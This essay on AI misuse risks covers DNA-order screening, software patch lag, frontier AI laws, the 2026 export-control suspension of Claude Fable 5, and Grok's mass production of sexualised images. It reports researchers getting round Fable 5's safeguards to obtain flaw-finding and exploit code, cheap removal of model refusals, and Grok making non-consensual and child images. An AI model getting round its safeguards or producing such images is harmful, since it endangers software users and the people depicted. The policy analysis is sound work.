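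The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even more weight on preparation. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity, it will transform society gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". He recommends spreading the benefits of AI and making society more resilient, or better able to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the two argue that restrictions on AI companies depend on a single barrier that one cheaper training method could break, whereas resilience spreads the defences across many organisations. They add that maintaining the restrictions would also mean controlling open-weight models, and eventually which AI research people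 may share.

Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely because they know their own systems and can examine those systems closely. This is a good precedent for finding flaws but a weaker one for the rest of an attack. The older tools did not carry out the remaining steps for a beginner, whereas the models that the FortiGate attacker used could also plan the attack and write the code. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. Teenagers brought down major websites, and worms caused billions of dollars in damage.

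The two camps agree on a good deal. Toner is open to each kind of control that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and she supports keeping new models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest intervention and think tests before release could give defenders more time. They also recommend screening DNA orders, the practice that Hendrycks and colleagues base their safeguards against malicious AI use on.

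They mainly disagree about what to do once a capability can no longer be contained. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep trying to restrict it, while Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, would rely on the preparations already made. The lags measured in 2026 favour the second approach, because they were a few months and nobody has shown how to stretch them into many years. But people may not prepare even when they have time. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to massive investment in fast defences against the next one.

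Toner does not promise that defences will be ready in time either. She thinks a very fast advance could bring several new threats at once. Someone might also find a way to make models already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer for preparing defences.

### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories that need synthetic DNA buy it from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. These checks are the same whether the buyer got the plan from an AI model or a textbook.

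Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more harm with AI. The Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Although it had trained chemists and its own chemical plant, its attempts at biological weapons failed. A model might have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but such a group would still need biological materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

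The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, says its members account for about 80% of the market. They have agreed to screen orders, but that share overstates the protection, because an attacker will look for a company that does not screen. Screening can also fail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them.

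Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's suppliers worked with the researchers to improve it until it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A fix like this can reach every company that uses the software. Desktop machines that make DNA are harder to deal with because their owners don't have to order DNA from a company. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy such a machine.

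The law has moved much more slowly than the software. The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, beginning in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The original framework would not have applied to private buyers using their own money. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have made screening compulsory for suppliers, but it did not pass. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

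Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer, the time to prepare before a capability spreads, had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. That summer's trial with novices suggests that this warning came early. The warning gave governments more time than the usual lag between closed and downloadable models, but the United States spent part of that time reopening its only screening framework.

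If an attacker gets past screening and releases a pathogen, the remaining defences are slower. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials received approval in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and most people in the world waited much longer for a dose. Governments can prepare some defences without knowing which pathogen to expect. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. A government could buy masks within a year, but researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

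### Finding, fixing and installing

In computer security, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, publish it and get people to install it. Strong models help most with the early steps, which is the reason to give defenders access before the public gets it.

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Later that month, Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. These are the organisations' own figures, and a flaw does not always lead to a usable attack. Even so, finding flaws was no longer the slowest step in securing software.

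Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox started from such fixes, so the time between publication and installation matters more than it used to.

Fixing a software flaw often takes months. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls and similar devices on the edge of a network over the year, taking a median of 32 days. If the maker takes all 90 days and the owner another 32, a fix takes about four months, roughly as long as the shortest recent lag before a capability spread. Devices that nobody fixes remain open to attack however long the lag is.

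Delays like this caused great damage before AI was a factor. Microsoft published a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry ransomware spread through computers that still had the flaw, including many in British hospitals.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay "patch lag" and say that infrastructure software can go unpatched for years or even decades. Updates can be delayed because a system cannot stop running for long enough, the original developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. They accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be more resilient. Their case for restricting access is therefore strongest for water plants and power grids, and much weaker for the software most people use every day.

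Early access to a new model does not guarantee protection, even where fixes are quick. Some people argue that defenders can always use the newest model against attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but a commenter on her article objects that "automation isn't automatic", because someone has to build the tools and learn to use them. Other defences need no model, such as a second login step, which would have stopped most of the FortiGate break-ins.

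### Why some defences take longer

The table compares these defences with the lag measured for hacking, which is only a rough guide for biology.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within the lag? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a browser that updates itself | Days to weeks after the fix is written | Yes | The software maker |
| Fix for a company's own servers or firewalls | About four months if the owner acts promptly | Barely | The maker and each owner |
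| Replacement of old software in power or water systems | Years | No | Utilities and their customers |
| Update to DNA-screening software | Months | Possibly, but only at suppliers that screen | DNA suppliers |
| New vaccine | Nearly a year to approval, longer for most people | No | Mostly governments |

A software maker can send the same fix to a billion devices almost at once, and can usually withdraw it if something goes wrong. A vaccine takes longer because it has to pass safety trials, and then factories have to make every dose and health workers have to give it. Updating old industrial equipment can also be slow, because engineers may have to visit each site, test the change and wait for a planned shutdown. Repairing damaged equipment can take even longer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attackers could burn out large electrical transformers, which can take years to replace.

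Work on the slow defences therefore needs to begin before a model has the dangerous capability, which means spending money based on a forecast. That is hard to justify to voters and shareholders, since the forecast may be wrong. But much of the work would be useful even if it is. Better disease monitoring also helps against natural epidemics, and replacing old control software also protects a water plant from hackers who do not use AI.

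### Who pays

A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers, while a competitor that skips the checks can charge less. The benefit goes to everyone the screening protects from an engineered disease. Nielsen describes many kinds of safety as public goods, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. A rule that binds every supplier would remove the competitive disadvantage, but a rule limited to federally funded buyers leaves much of it in place.

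AI companies have paid for some of the defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, plus $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. This mainly funds finding and fixing flaws, and does not pay for a small hospital to replace a machine that cannot be patched. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts "important but insufficient", and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

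They think governments have neglected this work because it requires passing laws, finding money and getting many agencies to cooperate, all of which the US government has become bad at. An order to a few AI companies is much easier to issue, but it mostly gives governments more time, and somebody still has to do the slower work before that time runs out.

Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their models cause, including harm from models they publish. Such a tax would make the companies that create the risk pay for part of the defence. It would be hard to set, since the same models also benefit people who do not pay for them and the worst harms have not happened yet. A foreign developer that gives its models away might pay nothing. Governments can start building defences before they solve these problems, by paying for screening, stockpiles and new control systems out of ordinary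 taxes, as they do for flood defences.

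## What do existing laws do about the developer and the lone user?

Existing law covers both the companies that build AI models and the people who misuse them. The European Union and California require developers of the largest models to prepare for severe risks and report serious incidents, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Someone who commits a crime with a model's help faces the same criminal law as any other offender. These laws work much better against a company that runs a model than against a person who has downloaded one.

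### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers have further duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

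The Commission can place a model below this threshold in the stricter group, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong there. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties by fining a company or ordering it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks and securing unreleased model weights, publish a report on each new model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is a model that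 gives someone expert help with a biological weapon.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in a bill, SB 315.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
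| Who has the main duties | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
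| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement powers | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The two American laws mostly make companies describe their precautions and disclose their failures. Neither requires state approval before a release. At its average revenue for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about 12 minutes, so a fine of that size would hardly deter it by itself. Three percent of its revenue from those nine months would be about $1 billion, enough to affect a decision.

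All three laws allow a developer to publish a model's weights. The EU waives some documentation duties for open-source models without systemic risk, and the American laws make no exception for open models. A developer above the thresholds therefore has to look for dangers before it publishes, while the results can still affect its decision. The Commission's power to order a recall would achieve much less once copies are in circulation.

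People who modify a published model are mostly outside these rules. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model at the EU threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $4 million of rented chip time at the prices used earlier. Removing a model's refusals for $200 takes about one twenty-thousandth as much compute. California's law similarly covers only people who use enough compute themselves to reach its threshold. An amateur who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model therefore breaks none of these laws, although using the model to commit a crime is still illegal.

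Some developers also fall outside them. DeepSeek's V3, which anyone can download, took too little compute to train to reach either threshold.

### What the US government asks companies to do

Congress has passed no comparable law, so the federal government relies largely on agreements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the order as setting up a voluntary framework in which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

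On 29 September, Trump signed a further accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls and an external auditor. It has no legal force. It might still help the government learn of a danger early, but no Chinese developer signed it, and it places no duties on users.

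None of this gave federal officials clear power to stop a release. When they wanted to stop one, ten days after the June order, they turned to export law.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

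The letter also covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the letter arrived, said the company was switching off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models remained available.

The reason emerged over the following days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links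 to China.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a program and repair its flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

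Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI, the testing centre inside the department that issued the order, judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them. If the tests are right, the order took a model off the market because of abilities that an attacker could immediately get elsewhere.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. The model with fewer safeguards came back before the one Anthropic had made safe for the public. That order made some sense, because officials could check a list of a hundred institutions but not hundreds of millions of users. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained Fable 5 the next day.

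Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Sobhan reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

### Was it legal?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied to people from every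 country, and he did not say in the letter what military use the models had.

It was harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when Fable 5 answers a foreigner's question. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights.

The department's past advice also weakened its case. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department said that using software remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, also suggests that existing law does not cover remote use.

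The government could respond that the risk of distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to transferring it. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The export rule on foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though a patient expert can reconstruct something like the original code from them. If that possibility does not make handing over a program an export, the possibility of distillation probably does not make answering a question an export.

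Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a narrower theory, under which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop tools already under export control, such as certain hacking equipment. That would justify blocking particular answers, but it is a weak basis for cutting off every foreign user. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including some who are needed to fix the safeguards.

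On 23 June, a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew it a week later, but the department kept its broad view of its powers. In November it applied similar reasoning to foreign companies that rent advanced chips remotely.

### What the order could reach

Whatever its legal weakness, the order worked within hours. A hosted model has one operator, and a government with authority over that operator can cut off every user at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners that month at officials' request, without an order.

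However, the order was poorly targeted. It restricted only foreigners, so as written it would have left an American hacker free to use Fable 5. In practice, it cut off every harmless customer, as well as the defenders who had just received Mythos 5. Those defenders lost two weeks or more of a lead over attackers that usually lasts only a few months.

A government with this much discretion might also use it against companies it dislikes. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it reinforced the European Union's need for AI sovereignty.

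Anthropic does not object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that independent testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a defined procedure. Such a law would make the power fairer and easier for courts to review, but it would still apply only to models with an operator, unless the government tested models before anyone published their weights.

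### Punishing the user

A lone user who misuses a model can be prosecuted under existing criminal law. Breaking into computers is illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain, whatever tools the intruder uses. Fraud, extortion and possessing a biological weapon are also crimes, with or without a model's help. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year prison sentence for making ransomware with the help of generative AI.

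Punishment deters people who weigh the gain from a crime against the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster expects to make $20,000 and considers a conviction as bad as losing $300,000. If the chance of conviction is 5%, the expected loss is $15,000 and the fraud looks worthwhile. If police raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $30,000 and it no longer does. AI may weaken this deterrent, since it lets one person attempt many more frauds, possibly from a country whose police will not cooperate.

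Punishment afterwards also suits fraud because the damage is limited. A court can order repayment, a prison sentence stops the offender for a while, and investigators learn how the next fraudster is likely to work. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that regulating people beforehand has the advantage over making them pay for harm afterwards when they could not pay for all of it or would probably escape being sued.

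A lone individual who starts an epidemic can't pay for a million deaths, and one who expects to die in the attack has no reason to fear prison. Criminal law punishes some preparation. In the United States, possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon can lead to life imprisonment even if nobody gets hurt. But police have to learn about the preparation in time, which is harder if the person planned it with a model on a home computer.

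### Fake nudes as a test case

Sexual images made without consent are a good test of these laws, because one unskilled person can already produce them in seconds at almost no cost. The most notorious case involved Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, which is built into his social network X. In the last days of 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute, according to 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

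The estimate also covers images without nudity. One fake showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Grok's users also made nude images of real people, including minors.

Regulators quickly put pressure on X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Within days it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. The changes made Grok much harder to misuse, but Reuters reporters who tested it afterwards could still sometimes get sexualised images.

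The affair also led to a ban on such tools, which the European Parliament added to its proposed changes to the AI Act in March. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or offer an AI system in the EU that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the ban could also cover ordinary image generators if users can predictably get such images from them without much technical effort and the provider has not protected against it.

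Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This gives X a strong reason to keep Grok's restrictions. A small website with an anonymous owner outside Europe has much less to fear, because regulators may be unable to collect a fine.

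Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found 181 websites for undressing people in photographs. Together the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, including the months after X restricted Grok. On the day the EU ban began, nine of the ten most popular such sites in the EU were still online, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation.

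One day is too short to judge the ban, but countries prepared poorly to enforce it. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's approach of going after the companies that lead users to these tools is more promising, because a website can quickly move abroad but still needs visitors. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop undressing apps from spreading through their services. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness would include payment companies as well. The websites also need a way to charge users.

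People who run an image model at home are largely outside the ban, because the AI Act imposes no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. That leaves them to ordinary criminal law. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has gone further, and since February 2026 it has been a crime there to create such an image of an adult, even if the creator never shares it.

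These criminal laws work best when the image circulates, because then the victim can complain and the police have something to trace. If a person makes an image on a home computer and shows it to no one, the police will rarely hear of it. The harm to the victim is usually smaller in that case, but it can become much greater if the image later leaks.

Nobody has published a count of how many images the Grok restrictions prevented, and some users surely went to other tools. But many people who will type a request under a photograph will not search for an obscure website, pay its owner or install a model. Even if users had made two in three of Grok's images with other tools instead, the restrictions would have prevented about a million images in an eleven-day period like the first.
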